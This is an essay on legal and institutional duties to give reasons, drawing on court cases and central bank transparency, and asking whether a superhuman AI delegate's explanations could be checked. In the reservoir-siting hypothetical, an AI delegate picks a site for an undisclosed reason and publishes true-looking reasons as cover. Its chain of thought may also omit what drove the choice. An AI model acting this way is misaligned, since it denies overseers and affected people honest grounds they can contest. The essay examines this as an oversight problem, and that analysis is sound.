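# Duties to Give Reasons, and Whether a Superhuman AI's Explanations Could Be Checked

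## What a duty to give reasons is, and what a superhuman delegate changes

A duty to give reasons is a legal or institutional requirement that decision-makers state the grounds for their decisions to the people affected or to the public. Judges meet the duty by writing opinions, central banks by publishing minutes, and licensing agencies by sending letters explaining why they refused an application. Readers of these documents usually know less about the subject than the writers, and one purpose of the duty is to let readers object anyway. How far they could still do so if the decision-maker were an AI system more capable than any human reader depends on how readers now use the reasons they get.

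### Three decisions and their readers

In June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix and published an opinion giving its reasons. Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, checked the opinion against the cases it cited and on 22 July sent the judge, Julien Neals, a list of errors. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion said courts had let three of the cited suits proceed when they had in fact dismissed them, and several quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In October, answering questions from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), Neals (2025) explained that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research against the rules of his chambers, and that an early draft had gone onto the public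 docket without the usual review.

Lichtman needed only the opinion, the cited cases and a lawyer's training to find all of this. He had not asked the judge to reconsider the ruling itself, and it did not change. In August, Neals (2025) gave new reasons over sixty pages in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* and again let the suit proceed.

Central bank minutes carry no right of appeal, so they serve readers in other ways. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, the official interest rate that affects what people pay on mortgages and business loans. In December 2025 the committee cut it from 4% to 3.75% by five votes to four, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025). A month earlier, as Reuters reported, the committee had for the first time set out the views of its individual members. The governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted confirmation that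 the slowdown in inflation would last before he backed a cut. An outsider can check that statement against the next inflation figures and Bailey's next vote. People can also use the minutes to plan. Borrowers learned from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) that the committee thought further cuts likely but expected the judgement to become "a closer call".

The third document is the letter in which Transport for London (TfL), which licenses minicab operators in the capital, refused to renew Uber's licence on 25 November 2019. Its main grounds were that Uber had committed a series of regulatory breaches since June 2018, that it had failed in its reports to recognise how serious some of them were, and that a review by the consultancy Cognizant had rated its handling of software changes below the standard for a company in its position. One flaw had let 24 people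 make 14,788 trips on other drivers' accounts. The law gives a refused operator 21 days to appeal. After an earlier refusal in 2017, TfL's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* confirmed that the company could keep operating until its appeals ran out.

Uber appealed. In Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), the company's counsel declined to argue that the refusal had been wrong when TfL made it. The court had to decide whether it was wrong at the time of the hearing, ten months later, so Uber used the grounds in TfL's letter as a list of problems to fix. It changed its software procedures and hired KPMG to examine them. TfL then had PA Consulting examine both the changes and KPMG's work, and PA agreed that Uber had closed the major gaps. Breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. The judge, Tanweer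 Ikram, granted a licence for 18 months. If TfL had refused without giving grounds, Uber would have had to guess what to fix.

### Adequacy, honesty and the reviewer

Each of these decisions came from a *delegate*, meaning a person, body or AI system with authority to decide on behalf of others. For example, the government chooses the inflation target, and an Act of 1998 leaves the Bank to set policy to meet it. A *reason-giving duty* is the requirement that a delegate state its grounds. The duty is less universal than the three cases suggest. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. The legal scholar Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, thinks some administrative decisions are too simple to need much explanation (a ticket for a driver filmed passing a red light) and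 others are too minor (an online application for a fishing licence), provided that the person can still appeal to a human.

A reader can ask whether the stated reasons for a decision are adequate and whether they are the real ones. Reasons are *adequate* if, taken as true, they support the decision by the standards that apply to it. The Uber appeal was largely about adequacy, because the company barely disputed TfL's facts. Ikram had to decide whether Uber was a "fit and proper" operator given that record and the repairs, and he held that the test does not demand perfection. Lichtman objected to false statements about earlier cases in the CorMedix opinion, so their adequacy was hardly at issue. Checking whether stated facts are true is separate from judging adequacy, and often easier.

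*Honesty* is whether the stated reasons are the ones on which the delegate made the decision. Lawyers discuss a similar idea, which they call candour. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which judges must not knowingly write what they believe is false or misleading, from a wider sense that also calls for disclosing weak points in their reasoning and influences that may have moved them psychologically. Honesty as defined here is closer to the wider sense, and it does not depend on intent. A judge who sincerely misremembers why she ruled has not lied, but her stated reasons fail the test. We can therefore ask whether an AI system's stated reasons match what determined its output without first settling whether the system has beliefs or can lie.

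Testing honesty requires a different kind of evidence. An association of taxi drivers joined the Uber case and alleged that the company had covered up the fraud involving drivers' photographs. Ikram looked at who had known what and when, and heard Uber's witnesses in person. He concluded that the misleading reports came from "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead", which he could not have established from the reports alone. The dispute concerned Uber's reports to its regulator rather than the grounds of an official decision, but the same method can test whether those grounds were stated honestly.

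An explanation is *assessable* by a given reviewer if that reviewer can test its adequacy or its honesty with the time, skill and evidence available. A lawyer with a case database could assess the CorMedix opinion, for example, but presumably most of the company's shareholders could not. A reviewer may also be able to test an explanation's adequacy but not its honesty. *Contestability* is the ability of an affected person or outside body to challenge a decision with a real chance of having someone review or reverse it. Reasons help with that, as do a deadline long enough to meet, a tribunal with power to overturn the decision, and permission to carry on in the meantime, all of which Uber had.

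### The premise that somebody can follow

Human duties to give reasons rest on the assumption, which rarely needs stating, that someone outside the deciding body can follow the reasons well enough to find fault with them. That person need not be the one the decision hurts. An appeal judge, a rival expert, or a journalist with good advisers is enough.

In the Uber case the judge could rely on KPMG and PA Consulting to audit a software release process. Neither side challenged their findings, and he adopted them. He gave weight to TfL's long experience as a regulator but still reached his own view, because he could draw on expertise that matched TfL's. Outside readers of the Bank of England are similarly close in expertise to its rate-setters. Before the November 2025 meeting, most economists polled by Reuters expected a 6–3 vote to hold the rate, and the committee held it by 5–4.

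A *superhuman delegate* is an AI delegate that is more competent in its field than every available human reviewer. The definition depends on the field and on which reviewers are available, so a system could be a superhuman delegate in hydrology but not in contract law. Where a system does meet the definition, there is no equally competent human consultancy available to check its work.

The AI systems most likely to supply reasons in prose are language models. A language model is a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. It produces its output a fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the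 answer. But most of the computation consists of numerical operations inside the model, and nothing guarantees that the chain of thought records everything in them that mattered.

### Four hundred pages and a village

Suppose a government asks a superhuman delegate to choose one of ten sites for a reservoir. The delegate chooses a valley that contains a village, and publishes 400 pages of reasons covering geology, rainfall, cost, wildlife and the people who will have to move. The villagers want to contest the choice.

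They start as Lichtman did, by checking what they can. They know how many houses there are and whether the map puts the school in the right place. They hire a hydrologist, who can redo the arithmetic and look up the cited surveys. If the delegate has made a plain factual mistake, they have a fair chance of finding it. The document's length makes checking harder, but more readers would solve that.

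The difficulty is in judging whether the reasons are adequate. Suppose the case for this valley depends on a prediction of how water will move through fractured rock under all ten sites over eighty years, made with a method that no living hydrologist has mastered. If the villagers' expert finds no error, there may still be one that she cannot see. If she finds a step that looks wrong, the mistake may be the delegate's or her own, and the appeal judge is no better able to tell which. A third expert can settle an ordinary dispute between experts, but here any third expert would be in the same position as the first.

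Honesty raises a separate problem. Suppose the deciding factor was a prediction that this village would put up the weakest legal fight, and the 400 pages on rock and rainfall came afterwards. Every page might be true, and the reasons might even be adequate, since the valley could be a good site, but the villagers would still want to know what decided the choice. They could ask a human planning department for emails and question its officials under oath. If the planner were an AI system, they might get its chain of thought, if anyone had kept it, but they would then need some reason to think it was complete. People also commonly suspect human officials of hiding their real reason when the official one is too weak for any competent person to have acted on. The villagers would lose that clue, because a reviewer can't use it without being able to tell a weak argument from a strong one in the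 field.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better and fairer decisions, due process for those affected, respect for people as agents, and the authority of the decision-maker. They argue that machine explanations aimed at ordinary users serve only the last of these well. On their account, much of the duty's force comes from making a human decision-maker slow down, think of colleagues and worry about reversal on appeal, and an algorithm is not under that pressure. Its explanation still makes a decision easier to accept, whether or not the decision deserves acceptance, and fluent writing makes this problem worse.

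Part of their argument is now dated. They had in mind mainly techniques that produce a simplified account of a prediction after it is made, which the predicting system does not itself use. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can shape it, so requiring a model to reason in writing might improve its decisions, much as it is supposed to improve a judge's. Their worry about persuasive explanations for wrong answers does not depend on whether the explanation shaped the answer.

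A milder form of the problem has already reached public administration. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reads the draft and signs or revises it. Pasquale fears that referees with productivity targets will approve whatever reads plausibly, and experts he cites add that a court hearing a further appeal cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Still, the Nevada referee could find a mistake if given the three hours, whereas nobody reviewing the reservoir decision could do so, however long they had.

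The reservoir delegate is hypothetical, and present systems are an imperfect stand-in for it. In 2026 AI systems do better than human experts at some tasks and worse at others, sometimes within a single field. Researchers can test a system's explanations on questions whose answers people already know. They can then catch a misleading explanation, but they can't be sure that a reviewer without the answer would have caught it too. Researchers can also study tasks at which systems outperform experts, but many of these, such as playing a board game, end in a result that anyone can verify. The choice of a reservoir site is much harder to verify, because the other nine sites stay unbuilt and nobody observes how they would have performed.

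## How courts and agencies are held to their reasons

If US federal officials had chosen the valley, the villagers could have challenged the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. To make a general rule, for example, an agency publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment with data or objections. It then issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. People harmed by the rule can sue, and the agency must give the court its record, including the studies it used and the comments it received. The judges normally hear no new evidence. They decide whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". If it was, they can set it aside or remand it (send it back for the agency to decide again).

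### The grounds the agency gave

The Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) limits which arguments judges will consider in support of an agency's decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a company that owned water, gas and electricity firms. While the SEC was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which would have given them more than 10% of the common stock in the new company. The SEC conceded that they had bought honestly and at a fair price, but it made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest because, it said, earlier court decisions barred people in a position of trust from trading in this way.

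Justice Felix Frankfurter examined those decisions and found no such prohibition. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the order was justified because the Commission knew from experience how much power managers have over a reorganisation. Frankfurter accepted that the Commission could have relied on that experience, but it had not done so in its order, and the Court would not uphold the order for a reason the Commission had not given.

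Courts are more lenient when they review lower courts or Congress. An appeal court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated. Frankfurter justified the stricter rule for the SEC by explaining that Congress had entrusted this policy judgement to the agency alone, so judges who supplied a better reason would be making the agency's decision for it. If the same rule applied to a superhuman delegate, nobody could defend its choice of valley with an argument first made at the hearing. This would be a useful protection because a language model can write a plausible case for almost any result on request.

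Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's purpose was already clear and that the Court could only make it "use more words". He was partly right. The appeal court noted in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* that the SEC reaffirmed its order in February 1945 without taking new evidence. This time the SEC relied on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, quoted Mark Twain: "The more you explain it, the more I don't understand it."

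The managers got a clearer explanation but still lost the shares. The second round also shows that the rule does little to secure honesty. The SEC had to stand by whichever ground it published, but the Court did not ask whether the new ground was the actual reason for a result the SEC had first reached in 1941. American courts seldom look for pretext, meaning a stated reason that did not motivate the decision, although the Supreme Court found it in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). A remand has some force partly because it takes up an agency's time and staff. An AI system could produce a new statement of reasons for the same result in minutes, which would make Black's objection much stronger.

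### Looking for the missing paragraph

In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice Byron White set out what a court should look for in an agency's stated reasons. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered that all new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts by model year 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but it withdrew the requirement in 1981. By then, carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly of a type that owners could easily detach and leave detached. NHTSA said it could no longer predict much benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion, and insurers sued.

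White wrote that an agency's rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to a difference of view or to expertise. NHTSA had ignored an important aspect of the problem. If people would detach the belts, it could have required airbags instead, but it did not include a sentence about that option in its statement. It also did not separately consider belts that do not detach.

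All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain these omissions, but they split five to four over the detachable belts. White thought the agency had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Justice William Rehnquist thought NHTSA's explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones, but the cars in the surveys would not start with the belt undone, and their buyers were somewhat untypical. The majority still left it to NHTSA to judge whether the figures would hold for other drivers.

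The remand had more effect here than in *Chenery*. According to the Justice Department, a new 1984 version of the standard required passive restraints in the front seats of new cars, with some exceptions.

The justices could see that a paragraph on airbags was missing without knowing any engineering. They agreed on that but divided over an inference from evidence. I expect a superhuman delegate would leave few such omissions. It could discuss all ten reservoir sites, cite every survey and answer every objection. If its forecast of how water moves through the rock were wrong, the court would probably treat it as it treated the belt surveys, and leave it to the delegate.

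### England, Europe and Canada

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but many statutes require them to, and so do courts where fairness demands it. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords considered the case of prisoners serving life for murder. The Home Secretary set their minimum terms after receiving the judges' recommendations. Lord Mustill held that a prisoner was entitled to know the substance of the judges' advice and why the Home Secretary had departed from it. Without that information, the prisoner could not find out whether there was an error to challenge.

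*South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004) dealt with how good the reasons must be. A planning inspector had let Linda Porter, a Romany woman in poor health, keep her mobile home on protected land, and the council complained that his reasons were inadequate. Lord Brown disagreed, saying that reasons can be brief if they are intelligible and show what the decision-maker concluded on the main points in dispute. A challenger must also show that the defect in the reasons caused real prejudice. This is a weaker standard of adequacy than the one used here, because reasons can meet it and still fail to support the decision.

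The European Union has the broadest duty of the four systems. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes the duty as enabling individuals to challenge decisions and courts to review them. But an EU body need not answer every argument, so long as it sets out the decisive facts and legal points.

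Canada's Supreme Court made written reasons the centre of review in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives. The Court held that a reviewing judge should start from the official's reasons, ask whether they are coherent and fit the facts and the law, and expect more of them when the consequences for the person are severe. The official had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges, and Vavilov kept his citizenship. Earlier Canadian cases had let judges uphold a decision on reasons that the official could have given but had not. *Vavilov* limited this practice, which brought Canada closer to *Chenery*.

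### What a reason commits its giver to

These duties make officials say something about cases other than the one in front of them. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. He wrote that to give a reason is "to transcend the very particularity of that case" (quoted in Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, *Lost in Translation*, 2023). Suppose a council refuses to let a café open after midnight because people sleep within 20 metres of it. The refusal concerns one café, but the reason applies to every café that close to where people sleep.

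Schauer therefore thought that giving a reason commits the giver. If a bar 15 metres from a bedroom applies the next month, people will expect the council to refuse it too. The commitment is weaker than a promise, because the council can still permit the bar by pointing to a difference, such as thicker walls, or by admitting that its first reason was wrong. But it has to explain why it decided differently. If it had refused the café without giving a reason, its later permission for the bar would have been harder to criticise.

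This lets outsiders check a decision-maker even when they can't judge the reason itself. The café owner needs no training in acoustics to notice that the bar got its permission. The reservoir decision is harder to check. If the delegate's reason is a forecast about fractured rock, the villagers can see that the same reason must apply to some other valleys, but they can't tell which ones, so they would not know if the delegate broke its commitment at the next site.

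Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add some more practical uses to the four purposes of reason-giving that they identify elsewhere. Writing out a decision can reveal a gap in the argument for it. Someone who has lost can use the reasons to estimate the chance of a successful appeal before paying for one. Lawyers can use published reasons to advise clients whose affairs never reach a court, which is possible only because reasons apply beyond the case at hand.

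### Why juries say nothing

Parents and army officers have no legal duty to give reasons, and private companies have no general duty to do so. The American criminal jury is the hardest case to reconcile with a belief in reason-giving, because it can send someone to prison for life without explaining its verdict.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues offer several arguments for exempting juries from giving reasons. A jury decides a single case, and if it gave reasons it would start to make rules for others, which is not its job. Twelve people may also agree that a defendant is guilty but disagree about why, so a duty to agree on reasons could make verdicts almost impossible to reach. And because jurors must be unanimous, they have to argue at length, which restrains bad judgement even though they give no reasons. They infer that the law does not require reasons when something else disciplines the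 decision-maker.

I think that inference is right, but the jury's exemption would be hard to extend to a superhuman delegate. A jury decides only one case. A delegate that chose reservoir sites year after year would be setting a policy, and without explanations people would have to guess that policy from its choices. The trial also restrains a jury, because jurors hear both sides in open court and an appeal court can examine the evidence they heard and the judge's instructions.

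### Judges and leaded petrol

The closest human precedent for the villagers' problem is judges reviewing science they cannot evaluate. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, often faced this problem after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was created in 1970. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), vehicle makers challenged the EPA's refusal to give them an extra year to meet emission limits. The EPA had published its reasons with a technical appendix on its methods. Judge Harold Leventhal worked through the methods, found the EPA's forecast too doubtful to rely on, and sent the decision back. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that it should go back, but wrote that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" and similar matters to say whether the EPA's approach was statistically valid.

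They resumed the argument in a case about lead. The EPA had ordered that lead in petrol be reduced in stages to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979. People also take in lead from food, water and old paint, so it was hard to show how much harm came from petrol. A panel of judges first overturned the rules. According to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), it held that the EPA had to show that petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount was a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population. The following year all nine judges reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright began the majority opinion in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* by observing that people's ability to change their environment had outrun their ability to foresee the effects.

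Bazelon and Leventhal joined that opinion but wrote separately to disagree about how judges should review such decisions. Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to concentrate on the agency's procedures, so that scientists and the public could see the data and the objections and judge the result. Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the background to tell whether the agency had acted rationally, though he did not want them to settle technical questions. He thought no review at all would be better than "a charade" in which a court approves a decision it doesn't understand and makes it look sounder than anyone has shown it to be.

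Leventhal seems right to me about the charade, and Bazelon about the judges. Both relied on somebody outside the agency who could follow the science, Bazelon on other scientists and Leventhal on a judge who had learned from the parties' experts. Bazelon's procedures could still force a superhuman delegate to publish its data and answer questions, but the people asking would have to know which questions to ask.

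### How far courts defer

The Supreme Court soon rejected Bazelon's approach, holding in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts may not impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires. According to an account from the D.C. Bar, Bazelon would have let courts order cross-examination. Leventhal had more success. In 1970 he had written that an agency changing course must supply a "reasoned analysis", and McKarcher (2012) describes how the Supreme Court adopted this requirement in *State Farm*.

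Eighteen days before *State Farm*, however, the Court had deferred to an agency in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had instructed its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the instruction, noting that the Commission had considered the uncertainties and disclosed them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Court that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

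The two decisions are consistent, because the Commission had discussed the weak point in its case and NHTSA had said nothing about airbags. Still, under *Baltimore Gas*, judges defer most on the questions they understand least. That is reasonable when scientists outside the agency will object to a foolish prediction. But nearly every contested prediction by a superhuman AI delegate would be beyond what human scientists know, so a court that followed O'Connor would rarely interfere.

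*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a different kind of deference. For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, federal judges had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they must decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view. The Court left the APA's deferential review of facts and policy in place, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute. If the reservoir case came up today, judges would decide for themselves whether the law let the delegate count the villagers' weakness in court as a point in favour of the site, but they would still defer to the delegate's findings about the rock.

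The Court was still reviewing agencies' reasoning in 2024. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided a day before *Loper Bright*, it suspended a plan to cut smog, mainly because the EPA had not properly answered comments asking whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. The opinion as first published repeatedly confused nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The Court corrected the text. The mistake did not affect the ruling, because the justices could see that the EPA had not properly answered the question despite confusing the gases themselves.

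### What the judges had to go on

Judges could review these decisions without scientific training because other people had already examined much of the technical material. The insurers in *State Farm* paid claims after car crashes, so they had a strong financial reason to check NHTSA's statement line by line. In *International Harvester* the court had a report from the National Academy of Sciences, which had concluded that the technology to meet the limits was not yet available. A judge who could not have found the weak point in the EPA's forecast could still see that competent people disputed it and ask how the EPA had answered them.

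The file of public comments helps in a similar way. It records who raised an objection and when, and a judge can compare the objection with the agency's response. The agency's own staff and past statements can be even more useful, since the agency can't easily dismiss them as ignorant or self-interested. In *State Farm*, the Court relied heavily on NHTSA's earlier findings that airbags worked when it ruled against the agency. Before *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Census Bureau's own experts had advised against a citizenship question that the Commerce Secretary wanted to add.

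Even so, the arrangement was under strain by the 1970s. GAO's *Improving The Scientific And Technical Information Available To The Environmental Protection Agency*, a report by federal auditors, found that the EPA often had to make decisions based on inconclusive evidence and that many lawsuits followed. It recommended involving the agency's Science Advisory Board in every major technical decision. It also recommended that the National Science Foundation invite proposals for testing a "science court", in which scientists would argue opposite sides of a factual dispute before a panel of other scientists.

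In the reservoir case, a judge could use the comment file to confirm that the delegate had answered every objection, but would have no rival expert to assess whether the answers were sound. There would also be no dissenting memo from the delegate's staff, unless someone had other AI systems work on the same question and kept what they wrote.

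## What central banks publish about their decisions, and what it changes

Nobody can appeal against a central bank's rate decision, so a single decision is almost impossible to contest. But the main rate-setting committees normally meet eight times a year, so critics of one decision can try to influence the next.

Some of the pressure comes from legislatures. The chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank) testifies to Congress twice a year. The governor of the Bank of England answers questions from a committee of MPs, and must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target. Bond traders respond faster, demanding higher interest on long-term government debt if they think a committee is doing too little about inflation. Outside economists publish their own forecasts and criticisms. Whoever makes the appointments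 can also choose somebody else when a term ends, though this gives them no leverage over the six members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, who serve a single eight-year term.

### What the three banks release

All these critics depend on what the banks publish. At the start of 2026 the arrangements were as follows.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank (ECB) |
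|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and statement | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| Votes | Same day, by name | Same day, by name | Never routinely |
| Minutes or account | Three weeks later, views unattributed | Same day, with each member's own statement | About four weeks later, views unattributed |
| Forecasts | Four times a year, from each participant, unnamed | Four times a year, for the committee | Four times a year, from staff |
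| Transcripts | After five years | After eight years | None; minutes after 30 years |

The differences used to be larger. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the same three banks as of 2014, when only the Fed released transcripts and the ECB did not even release minutes. The usual defence of the ECB's secrecy about votes is that governments would otherwise press the governors of their national central banks to vote for the national interest. That defence depends on the idea that publishing a decision-maker's position can change it, which economists were able to test because of an accident at the Fed in 1993.

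### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Fed sets rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional Reserve Banks take part in the discussion, but only twelve people vote at a time. From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff erased the tapes afterwards. The staff did record over them, but first they typed up a transcript and kept a copy.

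Most members found this out in October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be less secretive. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event changed one condition for the people they were studying. They could compare how the same members spoke when they thought their words were private and when they expected the public to read them.

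Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members were less likely to object to the chairman's proposals after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. They used transcripts of meetings between 1989 and 1997, which show who objected because Greenspan proposed a rate at each meeting and the others responded.

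The raw numbers are small. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) counted objections in the same data, excluding 1993. Voting members objected aloud 48 times in 325 stated opinions before the change (15%) and 27 times in 320 after it (8%). Among the governors, objections fell from 17 to 5.

It is less certain that the transcripts caused the fall in spoken objections. The Fed had always published votes, so releasing transcripts should not have affected them, and in Meade and Stasavage's statistical model it did not. Yet dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13, a steeper drop than in spoken objections, so something else may have been making members agree. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, suggest that moderates had joined the committee or that Greenspan was working harder for consensus.

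They also measured the share of sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. It rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after. Most of the rise dated from Greenspan's arrival in 1987, and once they controlled for who was chairman, publication made no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but members can use many such words while still agreeing with the chairman.

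### More homework, fewer questions

Hansen and his colleagues thought publication might give committee members two motives. Members who expect outsiders to judge them may prepare better, which economists call discipline, but they may also avoid taking a position alone for fear of looking foolish, which is called conformity. Both motives should be stronger in newcomers, whose reputations are less settled, so the researchers compared how newcomers and veterans changed after 1993. Anything that affected the whole committee equally, such as a recession, would not affect the comparison.

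They followed the 19 members who were serving in October 1993, from four years before that date to four years after, and used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the economy from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, members respond to the chairman's proposal, mostly without a script.

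Newcomers showed more discipline in the first part. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, they increased their use of numbers by 48% of the earlier average and covered a wider range of topics. In the second part they still cited more numbers, but they asked fewer questions (down 52% on the same scale), spoke less often (down 34%) and covered a narrower range of topics. They seem to have read out a prepared position and then stayed quiet.

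The evidence that newcomers became less willing to disagree is weaker. Hansen and colleagues inferred disagreement from the topics a member raised, and on that measure newcomers became 3.5% more likely to go along with Greenspan. The result was no longer statistically significant when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct coding of objections, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

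To weigh the benefits of discipline against the harms of conformity, the researchers measured each member's influence by how well the topics they raised predicted what colleagues discussed later. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers had more worthwhile things to say, but it can't show that the committee chose better interest rates.

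Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimated how publication affected the quality of members' recommendations, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They modelled members as caring about both policy and seeming competent, and used the 1993 change in publication policy to separate the two motives. By their estimate, publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, with gains in recessions outweighing losses in booms. The main reason was that members who habitually leaned towards high or low rates suppressed that leaning to look competent and unbiased. The finding depends on the model, which has to infer what the right policy was.

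### Reasons written for readers

If that estimate is right, publication improved decisions partly by making members keep their leanings to themselves. Published reasons can therefore become more adequate but less honest. For example, a governor who dislikes high rates might argue from the data because people will read her words. She may then give better reasons while revealing less about what she would have done in private.

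Publishing transcripts can also move disagreement into earlier discussions that nobody transcribes. Swank and colleagues predicted that members who wanted to hide their differences would do this. They quote a memoir by Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who remembered the FOMC's presentations as prepackaged and the governors' own meeting the day before as a real exchange of ideas. The regional presidents did not attend that earlier meeting, which fits Iaryczower and colleagues' finding that disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among presidents. The governors' meeting doesn't explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out.

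Votes reveal even less than transcripts about members' disagreements. According to Iaryczower and colleagues, 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred rate change passed almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. A reader of the official statement learns the committee's shared reasons but little about how far one person's view determined the decision.

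All of this happened under a five-year delay. Minutes are published within weeks of a decision or on the same day, and the people who draft them know that traders will study every change of wording. A published reason is therefore partly an account of the decision and partly an attempt to influence its audience. An AI delegate's written reasoning could also become partly an attempt to influence its readers if developers trained the AI on how readers reacted.

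### What an outsider can test

Outsiders can check these documents by comparing forecasts with outcomes, though they must wait two years to check a forecast of inflation two years ahead. The Bank of England's main forecast has traditionally assumed that interest rates will follow the path markets expect, so if the committee sets rates differently, a gap between forecast and outcome doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was poor. A few misses are also weak evidence about forecasting skill when large shocks are rare.

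Checking consistency from one meeting to the next is quicker. In November 2025, for example, Bailey set a condition for backing a cut. Inflation fell from 3.6% in October to 3.2% in November, and he voted for a cut in December. If he had refused, readers could have asked what his real objection was. A single match doesn't prove that he gave his real reason, but readers would soon notice if a member repeatedly set conditions and ignored them when they were met.

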